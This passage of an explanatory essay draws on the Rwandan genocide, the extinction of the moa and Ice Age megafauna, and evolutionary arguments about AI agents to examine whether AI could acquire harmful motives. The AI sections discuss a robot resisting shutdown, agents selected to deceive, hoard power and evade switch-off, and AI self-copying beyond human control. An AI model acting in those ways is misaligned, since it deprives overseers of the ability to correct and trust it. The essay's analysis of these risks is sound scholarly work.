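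The RPF killed civilians too, including tens of thousands of Hutu. The political scientist Scott Straus complains that researchers seldom call those killers "perpetrators" or study them (2017, in *Studying Perpetrators*), so the evidence on motives comes from one side.

### What the killers said

In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 men, chosen at random from prisoners in 15 prisons who had confessed and been sentenced. Straus writes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that they gave many reasons for taking part, including threats from other Hutu, obedience, fear of the war, revenge, anger, personal rivalries and the chance to loot or take land. Most said they had joined after someone asked them face to face, usually an official, a locally powerful person or a group of violent men. Local leaders and young toughs formed a core, then recruited other men at home, in markets and in bars. Straus concludes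 in *The Order of Genocide* that fear and intimidation by other Hutu were the main drivers.

The men Straus interviewed were ordinary in age, education and family life, though he had expected monsters with racist ideas about Rwandan history. He could compare them only with census figures, because his university's ethics board did not let him systematically interview people who hadn't taken part. Omar McDoom, another political scientist, surveyed 294 Rwandans, including both people who had taken part and people who hadn't, and found few statistically significant differences between the two groups. Killers and non-killers had both felt threatened by the war, according to a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Review* of McDoom's book, so fear alone can't explain who killed.

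The accused were also older than typical murderers, averaging 34.7 years in an analysis of more than a million court cases, according to Science News. These courts also tried property crimes, but the figure still suggests that rivalry between young men, which explains much ordinary homicide, was not the main cause.

Social ties seem to have mattered more. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) recounts McDoom's finding that participants in one part of southern Rwanda were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods and households. McDoom attributes this mainly to peer pressure. But neighbours also share local leaders, and relatives share land disputes, so the clusters don't prove that peers persuaded people to join. Officials clearly affected the timing. Killing in that area began nearly two weeks after Habyarimana's death but only a day after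 the country's new president visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead.

An invented example shows how a few committed killers could draw in many others. Suppose a village has 100 men. Four will attack Tutsi whatever anyone else does, six will join once they see four attackers, and ten more will join once they see ten. The other 80 will always refuse. The group grows from four to ten to 20, which matches McDoom's figure of one in five, although only four men were willing to start. If the six had needed to see five attackers, the group would never have grown. Two villages with almost identical men could therefore have very different death tolls, and someone interviewing the men years later would struggle to explain the difference.

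Material gain also played a part. Human Rights Watch describes how the killing made Tutsi property available to anyone who could seize it. Verwimp (2003), in *An Economic Profile of Peasant Perpetrators of Genocide*, traced 350 rural households that researchers had surveyed before the genocide. Danning, citing Verwimp's work, reports that Hutu households with a participant had worked twice as many days away from their own farms as those without one. These families may have needed land or money more than others did, but working away from home may also have exposed them to more recruiters.

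### Reasons to distrust the answers

Prisoners have an obvious reason to say they acted out of fear or obedience, since it gives them an excuse. Many of the men Straus met blamed the government, with answers such as "there was a war and we were told to do this". Many of the former perpetrators Caspar interviewed in Rwanda and Cambodia also said they had simply followed orders. Surveys like these therefore probably overstate pressure and understate motives such as greed and hatred.

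Straus also interviewed no women. His sample missed some of the worst killers, who had died, stayed abroad or refused to confess, so the men he met were probably less violent than perpetrators in general.

Straus's deeper worry is that the reported motives don't seem strong enough to explain the acts. Fear of a militia might explain why a man first joined a search party, but many of these men went out on several days, in groups that killed babies and pregnant women. When Straus pressed them, some said that the Tutsi was the enemy and killing was the law. Others said that they had lost their minds or that the devil had seized them. Straus suspects that people can't always know what they are doing at such moments. If so, even killers who answered honestly may have been wrong about their own motives.

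People's behavior offers a partial check on what they said. According to Human Rights Watch, popular participation fell once the government looked likely to lose and people realized that anyone could be accused of helping the enemy. This suggests that many were weighing what they stood to gain or lose, since the approaching defeat should have made less difference if most had acted from hatred alone.

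### How much did radio matter?

The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners founded in 1993, called Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to kill them. Popular accounts often treat the station as a main cause of the genocide. If they are right, many participants may have come to hate Tutsi through propaganda only shortly before they joined the killing.

Rwanda's hills block radio signals in some villages but not in others nearby, and Yanagizawa-Drott used this to estimate RTLM's effect on the violence. Reception was partly a matter of chance, so a difference in violence between otherwise similar villages might be due to the broadcasts. He measured participation by prosecutions and found that about 12 to 13% more people took part when a village's RTLM coverage was one standard deviation higher. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no such effect.

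Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the national total, to the radio station RTLM. Of these, 22,000 committed organized violence, mostly as militia members. Only 6,000 of the 22,000 joined because their own village could receive the station. The other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages could receive it, presumably because recruits spread the violence.

Straus's evidence also suggests that radio had a modest effect. No prisoner named it as his most important reason for taking part. When asked directly whether radio had led them to attack, 15% of the 176 who answered said it had. Those men had committed more violence than the rest, but the most violent men may simply have been keener listeners. The recorded broadcasts were most extreme from mid-May onward, after most of the killing was over.

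Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, doubts even the 10% estimate. Whether people could receive the station at home doesn't show whether they listened to it. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people lived where they could receive the station. People elsewhere in Africa often carry radios to the fields or listen in groups, and one Rwandan militia member used to listen on the roof of his shop and tell his neighbours what he had heard. Danning also found that removing radio reception from the statistical model didn't make its predictions worse. Another researcher, who analyzed the same data for larger districts, found no significant link between reception and killing.

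These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they don't show that the effect was zero. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make the estimated effect too small. A factor behind a tenth of the violence might also add little to a model's predictions, because so much else varies between villages. The safest conclusion is that radio recruited a minority and that most men joined for other reasons. Radio could have recruited even that minority without making them hate Tutsi, because RTLM also made it clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property. That would matter to a man who only wanted their land.

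### Gain, safety and reputation

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. All three appear in the prisoners' answers, but some depend more on evolved drives than others.

An agent doesn't need such a drive to seek gain or safety. Even without feelings, it can seek either as a means to its goal, as the coffee robot does when it protects itself from shutdown.

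People can defend their reputation out of calculation as well as pride. A shopkeeper known to fight back may attract fewer thieves, and an agent without pride could work that out. But Hobbes observed that people also fight over trifles, such as a word or a smile. A man who would avenge an insult even if it harmed him and nobody ever found out cares about his standing for its own sake, which looks like an evolved drive. In Rwanda, the two motives were probably mixed. A man who joined a search party so that his neighbours wouldn't call him a traitor may have feared the shame, the beating that might follow, or both.

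### When nobody can trust a promise

Distrust can lead two sides into a war that they know will leave them both worse off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains how. Because fighting harms both sides, there should always be some way to divide a prize that both prefer to war. But agreeing on a division isn't enough if one side will later be strong enough to break the agreement.

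Suppose two sides are competing for a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Side A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, and A's chance will soon be only 0.3. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it waits, B could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a later war and will refuse any deal that offers less. That leaves A at most 0.4, so A attacks now.

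Both sides lose by this, because a war today gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, while a lasting agreement to split the prize 60–40 would give them 0.6 and 0.4. B would gladly promise that split, but A knows that B could demand a new one once it is stronger. In general, when war costs each side *c*, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 2*c*.

| Situation | A's expected result from attacking now | The most A can get by waiting | Outcome |
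|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.4 | A attacks |
| War costs each side 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Peace is possible |
| A's later chance of winning is 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Peace is possible |
| An outside power enforces a 60–40 split | 0.5 | 0.6 | Peace |

Neither side in this model is angry, proud or mistaken. But the model assumes that each side acts as one, that both know the odds, and that each cares only about its average share of the prize. It also assumes that a war would settle the dispute for good, and that B can't stop its own rise or pay A enough in advance to make up for it. If B could give up some of its weapons, for example, A's reason to attack might disappear.

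Rwanda's leaders faced a problem of this kind. The peace agreement required Hutu hardliners to share power with the RPF, the army they had been fighting, and the United Nations force meant to help had few resources and a weak mandate. The hardliners could reasonably expect to have less power once the RPF was in the government. The RPF may have had doubts too. Human Rights Watch considers the possibility that the RPF shot down President Habyarimana's plane because its leaders thought he would never allow the agreement to take effect. Nobody has shown that the RPF did it, but the suspicion illustrates how little either side could rely on the other.

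This can explain why leaders chose to resume the war, but it explains the genocide poorly. Killing farmers and infants did not destroy any RPF units. Hardliners may have believed RTLM's allegation that Tutsi civilians would help the rebels. But if the massacres were meant to win the war, they failed, since the RPF won in about three months. McDoom considers Rwanda's civil war similar to other African civil wars, so war alone can't explain why this one led to genocide. Straus thinks the violence may have escalated beyond what even those who started it foresaw. He also warns that interviews with low-level killers reveal little about why leaders chose genocide.

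Fearon's model fits the followers much worse. A farmer with a machete had no part in the negotiations, and whether he joined made almost no difference to who won the war. If he cared only about himself, he would have been better off letting other men fight, unless refusing was dangerous or he stood to gain by joining. A man who attacked because he believed he was defending the Hutu was acting out of loyalty to his group. Economists can describe that loyalty as a preference, but it doesn't come from purely selfish calculation.

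### Killing as a means and killing as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argue in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* that dehumanization, which many people would say makes such killings possible, contributes to only instrumental violence. They define dehumanization as failing to recognize that someone can think, plan, suffer and feel emotions such as love or anger. In instrumental violence, the attacker hurts the victim to get something else and has no particular wish to hurt them. Moral violence is violence the attacker thinks the victim deserves.

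They tested the idea in five online experiments with Americans. In the first, people who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more willing to accept how they were treated, with a correlation of 0.39. There was no such link for executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers. The second experiment found the same contrast for drone strikes. People who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more likely to support strikes that killed them, but there was no such link for strikes on terrorists.

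The third experiment asked 363 people how willing they would be to break a stranger's thumb. Some read about an ambitious, imaginative but insecure man named John, and others only about "a man". The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (not willing at all) to 7 (completely willing).

| Reason for breaking the thumb | John | "A man" |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of $2 million | 3.90 | 4.64 |
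| He recruits poor young women into prostitution | 4.13 | 4.04 |

Describing the stranger only as "a man" made people more willing to hurt him for money, but no more willing to hurt him as punishment. However, the difference between the two effects narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and this description is a very mild form of dehumanization.

The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining violence changes how people see the victim. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then saw less of a mind in the stranger, while those who imagined doing it to punish an evil person did not. When the evil person was asleep, and so already seemed to have less of a mind, imagining the punishment made participants see more of a mind in that person. This makes sense if people see punishment as pointless unless the victim can understand it.

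In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that dehumanization has nothing to do with moral violence. They combined earlier studies of 128,022 people and found that those who openly rated a group as less than human were more likely to support violence against it, even after accounting for how much they disliked the group. They argue that calling people subhuman can make them seem so depraved or dangerous that killing them feels like a duty.

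Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Landry and colleagues often measured dehumanization by asking how "evolved" a group was, which is very different from asking whether its members can feel pain. In a 2018 reply to other critics, Rai and colleagues defended their narrower definition as a strength. None of these studies observed real violence, so they are only indirect evidence about people who kill.

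RTLM's propaganda dehumanized Tutsi by calling them cockroaches, but it also attributed human intentions to them by accusing them of conspiring to rule over the Hutu. The prisoners Straus interviewed said they had seen Tutsi as neighbours, relatives and sometimes mentors, and he concluded that dehumanization didn't explain what they had done. If he is right, many of them killed people they still recognized as human, because they thought it was their duty or were afraid to refuse.

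If Rai and colleagues are right about instrumental violence, dehumanization contributes to it by weakening sympathy and guilt. An agent that had never felt either would lack the reluctance that some of the killers had to overcome, although it would also lack the hatred that drove others.

### What a calculating agent could have shared

Which parts of the killing might an agent have joined in if it had goals and could plan but had no human emotions or loyalties?

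| Part of the killing | Could such an agent share it? |
|---|---|
| Attacking an armed rival before it grows stronger | Yes, if it couldn't trust the rival's promises |
| Taking land and goods that nobody will protect | Yes, if they served its goals |
| Joining to avoid punishment for refusing | Yes, if the punishment would set back its goals |
| Killing every member of an ethnic group | Only if it judged them all to be obstacles or future threats |
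| Taking revenge for the president's death | Only to deter others |
| Risking its life for the Hutu as a group | Only if the group's survival was one of its goals |
| Joining out of shame, or killing from hatred | No |

We can't tell from the interviews how many deaths to attribute to each motive, and one man could have had several motives at once. But the motives depended on each other. A farmer who joined only to avoid a beating was making a calculation, yet he had something to fear because other men were angry or loyal enough to threaten him. Without that anger and loyalty, the hardliners might still have gone to war with the RPF, but they would have found it much harder to recruit one Hutu man in five. A leader who cared only about staying in power could have used other people's fear and hatred in the same way without sharing them.

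## Moa, mammoths and other extinctions: harm without hostility

The men who killed in Rwanda knew that the purpose was to destroy people, whatever their reasons for joining. Extinctions usually happen without any such purpose. The loss of the moa, nine species of wingless birds, is a clear case of side-effect harm. The first settlers of New Zealand wiped them out by hunting them for food, and so lost one of their main sources of meat.

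### How the moa disappeared

New Zealand had almost no native land mammals, so moa filled the role that deer or bison fill elsewhere. The smallest were the size of a turkey, while females of the largest species weighed up to 240 kilograms (Live Science, *Giant Extinct Birds Grew Up Slow*). Their only predator was Haast's eagle. Like many island animals, they were probably unafraid of people and so easy to kill (Mongabay, 2014).

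In *A new chronology for the Māori settlement of Aotearoa (NZ)*, Bunbury, Petchey and Bickler (2022) used 1,558 radiocarbon dates to estimate that the Polynesian ancestors of the Māori first settled New Zealand's North Island between 1250 and 1275 and its South Island between 1280 and 1295. Moa hunting began soon after 1300 and had stopped by about 1415.

The number of settlers is less certain. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024) simulated thousands of possible settlements and kept those that best matched the archaeological sites and the population Europeans found in 1769 (*Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*). The best matches began with a single group of about 517 people, whose numbers grew by 1% a year. Richard Holdaway and colleagues used the genes of living Māori to estimate that there were about 400 settlers.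 They calculated that only about 1,500 people lived in New Zealand at the height of moa hunting, or one for every 100 square kilometres (Science News, *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa*).

| Research team | First settlers | Arrival | End of the moa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 100 (assumed) | Mid-13th century | Most likely 1440–1445 |
| Holdaway and colleagues | About 400 | Early 14th century | At most 120 years after arrival |
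| Tomlinson and colleagues | About 517 | About 1244 | 100 to 300 years after arrival |

George Perry's team and Holdaway's team both date the end of the moa to the first half of the fifteenth century and disagree mainly about when people arrived. Perry's team checked 653 radiocarbon dates and found that the largest and smallest species died out at about the same time, according to Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014). Within 150 years of settlement, only a few small populations remained in remote mountains, and these lasted about another 50 years.

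Hunters took moa of every age. *Ancient DNA analyses of early archaeological sites in New Zealand* (Oskam, Allentoft and Walter, 2012) identified more than 50 separate eggs in the remains at one site, probably a large part of what the local birds laid. Male moa sat on the eggs, so hunters who found a nest could take the father too. That may be why male bones outnumbered female ones by 2.7 to 1 at the sites studied, although the count rests on only 11 bones.

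An earlier genetic study had suggested that moa were already in decline before people arrived. *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014) used more kinds of DNA and found large, stable populations that suddenly disappeared. Haast's eagle died out with the moa, another side effect of people looking for food.

### Why a small kill was enough

Growth rings in moa bones, similar to those in trees, show that some moa took almost ten years to mature. All living birds, including ostriches, reach full size within a year. *Postnatal ontogeny, population structure, and extinction of the giant moa* (Turvey and Holdaway, 2005) concludes that the largest moa bred slowly and probably lived a long time, which made them vulnerable to the loss of adults.

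A simple calculation shows why. Let *b* be the number of young birds that reach adulthood each year for every adult, *d* the share of adults that die naturally, and *h* the share that people kill. The number of adults is then multiplied each year by

1 + *b* − *d* − *h*

Suppose *b* is 7% and *d* is 5%. Without hunters, a population with room to expand grows by 2% a year. If people also kill 5% of the adults each year, it shrinks by 3% a year. The table starts with 100,000 birds.

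| Adults killed each year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stable or growing | Stable or growing | Stable or growing |
| 3% | 60,500 | 36,600 | 13,400 |
| 5% | 21,800 | 4,800 | 230 |
| 7% | 7,700 | 590 | 4 |

Any of these losses would barely affect a quail population that can grow by 50% a year. In a slow-breeding species, losing eggs matters less than losing adults. Taking a tenth of the eggs lowers *b* from 7% to 6.3%, which does less damage than killing one adult in a hundred.

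These rates of killing are realistic. In *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence of human arrival?*, Tomlinson and colleagues modelled six moa species and estimated that people took only 4 to 6% of the birds and 2.5 to 12% of the eggs each year. In their simulations, the moa survived only if people left at least half of New Zealand unhunted and took no more than 1% of the birds each year. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025) says such restraint would have been extremely difficult for settlers who relied on wild food.

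The number of birds each person killed is harder to estimate. Perry's team assumed 58,000 moa and 100 settlers whose numbers grew by 1% a year, and calculated that killing about five birds per person per year would have eliminated moa within 200 years. On those figures, the settlers would have killed 500 birds in the first year, under 1% of the total. Over two centuries they would have killed about 316,000, more than five times the original number, because the moa kept breeding.

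Later work makes this calculation look doubtful. Landcare Research's *How many moa?* uses the body weights and population densities of living flightless birds to estimate that New Zealand had between 0.5 million and 2.5 million moa. If there were 517 founders instead of 100, killing five birds each a year would total about 1.6 million over 200 years, which might have been enough to wipe out the lower number. If there were 2.5 million moa, hunters would have killed less than 1% of the original population even in the final year. So either there were fewer moa than that or people killed many more than five each. The second is quite possible, because hunters often ate only the best parts, such as the drumsticks, and left the rest. The dates of the extinction are therefore more certain than the claim that very light hunting caused it.

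The settlers gained nothing from the extinction itself. Bunbury and colleagues found that the South Island's population declined slightly between 1380 and 1420, as the moa disappeared and the climate became colder. But if 20 families hunted in one valley, a family that spared a moa would lose a meal and could expect only about a twentieth of the extra birds that resulted. Each family could therefore have reason to keep hunting even when everyone saw that moa were becoming scarce.

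### The large mammals of the Ice Age

The moa were a late case of a much larger loss. Almost 180 species of land animals weighing 45 kilograms or more, including mammoths, cave lions and giant ground sloths, died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, according to *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025). South America lost every plant-eater heavier than a ton, while Africa lost far fewer large species. People were spreading around the world during the same period, but the climate was also changing rapidly.

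Several recent studies attribute the extinctions of large mammals mainly to people. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (Lemoine, Buitenwerf and Svenning, 2023) used statistical models to test whether the spread of humans or changes in climate better predicted where large mammals died out, and found that the spread of humans did. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviewed evidence from many fields and found little support for any major influence of climate.

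Living animals also provide evidence, because a species that was once rare has less genetic variety today. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct their past numbers, and found that 91% had declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of *Homo sapiens* better than changes in climate. If climate or disease had killed off only certain species, some of the survivors should have become more common as their competitors disappeared.

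These three papers come largely from one group of researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Specialists as a whole are divided. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), which analyzed 360 papers, cites a survey in which ecologists tended to see humans as the main cause, while archaeologists and fossil specialists mostly considered the question open. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* argues that probably no single factor explains the losses, and that each region faced its own mix of pressures. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* still called the evidence inconclusive in July 2026.

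Archaeologists' main reason for doubt is that they have found few sites where people clearly killed these animals. Sometimes the last known fossils are also older than the first known traces of people. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, shows that such a gap can appear even when hunters caused the extinction. In the simulation, the number of prey next year is

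*A* + *rA*(1 − *A*/*K*) − *hH*

Here *A* is the number of prey now, *r* is their maximum growth rate, *K* is the most prey the land can support, *H* is the number of people and *h* is how many prey each person kills in a year. Surovell set *K* at 100,000, *r* at 14% and *h* at 0.75, and started with 100 people, whose numbers could grow by up to 1% a year.

The prey can replace at most *rK*/4, or 3,500 animals a year. If people kill 0.75 animals each a year, it takes about 4,700 people to kill that many, a population reached roughly 450 years after arrival. The prey are extinct by year 514. For most of that time the hunters leave few traces because there are so few of them, and then the animals disappear quickly. When Surovell drew 30 random dates each from the human and animal remains, the animals seemed to have died out before people arrived in more than half of the trials.

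This weakens an objection to the overhunting theory but doesn't show that the theory is true, because Surovell assumed overhunting from the start. In the simulation, each person also keeps killing 0.75 animals a year however rare the animals become, which makes extinction very likely. Prey died out in 99.1% of 10,000 versions with different settings.

Climate and hunting could also have combined to cause extinction. *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* draws on earlier simulations in which people had to kill more than 2.7% of a healthy mammoth population each year to exterminate it. In a population already weakened by poor conditions, 0.35% could be enough, about an eighth of that rate. A change in climate could therefore cause a mammoth population to die out under the same hunting it had previously survived.

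Cardini points out that most of these animals had survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. People were therefore probably the deciding factor in many places, even where climate did part of the damage. The evidence for any one continent or species is often much weaker than the evidence for the global pattern. The human role is clearer in New Zealand because the climate there was fairly stable when people arrived.

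### What makes humans unusual predators

Large predators and their prey often coexist for hundreds of thousands of years, so it isn't obvious why humans should be different. *The unique ecology of human predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that predators kill each year. Modern hunters and fishers killed adult prey at up to 14 times the typical rate of other predators. Most wild predators concentrate on young, old or sick animals because they are easier to catch, while people often want the largest adults. The calculation for moa shows why losing adults does so much damage to a population.

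In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (2023), Darimont, Cooke and colleagues examined records for about 47,000 vertebrate species and found that people exploit roughly a third of them. That is up to 300 times as many species as comparable predators take over areas of similar size. Much of this exploitation is for purposes other than food, such as medicine and the pet trade.

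Both studies describe a world of trawlers, guns and global markets, so their figures don't apply to people with stone tools. But a varied diet was probably just as important in New Zealand. If lions kill most of the antelope they depend on, the lions starve and the antelope can recover. Moa hunters could live on seals, fish and shellfish when moa became scarce, while still killing any moa they met.

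### Cats, rats and a snake

Predators without human intelligence have exterminated species too. In the 1890s, cats that arrived with lighthouse keepers on New Zealand's Stephens Island wiped out a flightless wren within a few years. The brown tree snake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. In 1987, the ecologist Julie Savidge traced the disappearance of most of the island's native forest birds to the snake. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) linked rats and other rodents to the extinction of 75 species and cats to 63.

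Intelligence isn't necessary for extermination. Snakes and rats have wiped out island species without planning to or knowing that their prey was nearly gone. They needed only a way to reach the island, prey with no defences against them, and enough other food to sustain them as that prey became rare. Moa hunters had far greater cognitive capacity than rats, but they also had these same advantages.

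But these cases don't show that intelligence is irrelevant, because people brought the cats, the rats and the snake, which couldn't have crossed that much ocean without a ship. The first Polynesian settlers also brought rats to New Zealand, and by the time Europeans came, at least 40 of the 131 species found only there had died out. Hunting, rats and fires all contributed.

Planning, tools and learned technique also made people more dangerous in other ways. Cats and rats mostly exterminate small animals or those whose eggs and young they can eat, while people with spears, fire and companions could kill a healthy adult mammoth. People could also learn new methods much faster than their prey could evolve defences. According to Bunbury and colleagues, moa hunting became important in the South Island within 25 to 75 years of the first settlement in the north. Holdaway's team calculated that the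 South Island's moa had at most five generations to adapt.

But people with modern brains did not cause extinctions everywhere they went. Cardini cites a study of islands that early humans inhabited during the Ice Age, which found no large human effect on wildlife until the last 12,000 years or so, when technology and population had changed. Innate intelligence alone was apparently not enough to have a large effect there. The damage people did also depended on what they had learned, how many of them there were and how vulnerable the animals were.

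Any version of the motivation explanation based only on hostile drives therefore has trouble explaining side-effect harm. The joint explanation does better, because people's wants led them to the animals and their abilities determined which ones they could kill. Its claim that motives decide whom an agent harms still needs a small change, because nobody chose to harm Haast's eagle.

### Why people save species

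People also go to great trouble to keep other species alive. After rats reached Big South Cape Island, off southern New Zealand, in the early 1960s, wildlife officers saved the South Island saddleback, a native bird that survived nowhere else, by moving 36 of them to nearby islands without rats. The population of the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot, has grown from 51 birds in 1995 to more than 200 now, and rangers track them by radio and give many of them extra food. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, in *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, found that New Zealand's surviving flightless birds have retreated to the same cold, remote mountains where the last moa lived, and people now try to keep the birds there alive.

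Cats and snakes never do anything like this, so human destructiveness can't be a simple consequence of human abilities. Cardini argues that there are no genes for environmental destructiveness, that culture can change quickly, and that the abilities that let people dominate other species could help restore them. Cardini is right about the abilities, but people would still have to want to use them for restoration.

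Sympathy may be one reason people protect kākāpō. Almost nobody eats the birds or makes money from them, and many people who pay to protect them will never see one. Curiosity, national pride and religious belief may also matter. But people in 1300 had much the same inherited capacity for sympathy as people today, so sympathy alone can't explain why conservation on this scale is so recent.

Hunters may have wiped out species partly because they did not know they could. A hunter who believes there are always more birds beyond the next valley has no reason to spare one. European naturalists did not propose that a species could disappear from the Earth until the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

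However, foresight protects a species only if the species' survival serves the planner's goals. Suppose a company owns a herd worth 100 that grows by 3% a year. The company can sell the yearly increase and earn 3 a year forever, or it can kill and sell the whole herd, invest the 100 at 5% and earn 5 a year. If it cares only about profit, it will exterminate the herd, however well it understands the consequences. The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument about whales in 1973. The argument assumes that the last animals are cheap to catch and that selling them all doesn't lower the price. It applies more easily to species that breed slowly.

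The company in this example also has no competitors, so it doesn't face the problem of 20 families sharing a valley. Rules and property rights can stop people from racing to kill the last animal, but they don't make a slow-breeding animal worth more alive than dead to an owner who values only money.

Wealth makes restraint easier. A country that farms its food can set aside half a forest, which settlers who depended on wild food could hardly have done. But wealth also pays for killing, as it did with the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic. The bird had probably been abundant before intensive hunting began, and *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* concludes that hunting alone could have exterminated it. As the birds became rare, collectors paid more for them, and in 1844 hunters in Iceland killed the last known breeding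 pair for a collector.

Mountain gorillas show how these causes can combine. They are close relatives of the gorillas Russell compares with people living alongside more capable machines. The mountain gorilla population has risen to more than 1,000, partly because guards and vets protect them and tourists pay to see them. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit. Even a government that cared only about revenue would have a reason to protect the gorillas, but only while enough tourists wanted to see them.

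## Whether AI systems acquire harmful aims without natural selection

Zador and LeCun are optimistic about AI because they think natural selection gave humans the desire to dominate and has not shaped machines. Even if they are right about humans, AI systems could acquire harmful motives in other ways. Competition between developers might work like natural selection. A model might copy motives from the human writing it learns from, or develop them from the rewards it gets in training. It might also harm someone without any special motive, if it works out that doing so serves an ordinary goal, as the coffee robot does.

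### Competition between developers

Natural selection doesn't require DNA or even living things. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents seem to meet all three. They differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies copy whatever sells.

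Hendrycks expects this process to favour agents with few scruples. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever it can profit from breaking the law undetected. Companies that insist on strict rules would lose business, and the agents that spread would tend to deceive people, gain power and make themselves hard to switch off.

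Over many generations, even a small advantage is enough for agents with few scruples to become the majority. If they start as 1% of all agents and their numbers relative to other agents grow by 10% per generation, this takes 49 generations. That is 49 years if a generation lasts a year, but less than a year if it lasts a week. Hendrycks stresses that AI generations could be much shorter than human ones.

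Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent's information spread at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. An AI that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. The argument therefore covers harm done as a side effect as well as hostility. It differs from instrumental convergence because an agent that hoards power may spread less successfully than one that shares it with similar agents.

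### AI as a domesticated species

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Belyaev's foxes became tame in a similar way. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but that his conclusion about selfishness holds only under a narrower one, blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

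In the example of the unscrupulous agents, the outcome depends heavily on who does the choosing. If customers and regulators reject agents that break the law, so that the number of such agents falls by 10% per generation relative to the others, then by the same calculation their share falls from 1% to about 0.006% over 49 generations.

Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He argues that developers are not free to choose the safest agent because they have to choose one that keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial selection from natural selection here.

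Boudry and Friederich answer that competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights, regulators demand them and a disaster can ruin an airline. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't understand how it works inside. But they point out that people bred tame animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

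A weakness of the comparison with aviation is that everyone notices a plane crash, while customers might not notice that an agent had deceived them. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits likely to spread. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that a human breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Domestication should therefore work well for faults that people can see, but much less well for an agent that only looks careful.

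A domesticated AI may also be unsafe, because Boudry and Friederich use "domesticated" to mean only that people control which systems get copied. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Boudry and Friederich say that AI would "go feral" if systems began copying themselves without human supervision. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money, they could evolve by blind selection, which Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks would be very dangerous. This might happen through human error, or because someone deliberately set up a contest for survival. Escape from human control would not by itself make selection blind, because a highly intelligent system might plan its own successors.

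Boudry and Friederich have the better argument for now, because companies still decide which models to train, release and retire. But their conclusion is narrower than Zador and LeCun's, since they explicitly leave instrumental convergence aside. They also dismiss the worry that a selfish AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, because this assumes the AI is already selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it offers little reassurance if selfishness can arise without natural selection.

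There is some direct evidence that developers can train good traits into a model. OpenAI found that rewarding truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and similar traits produced broad improvements on safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got the same result with one small open model, but much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the other models and that newer models had less room to improve. These results give the domestication view some support, but they don't show that the method works reliably.

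### Motives copied from human writing

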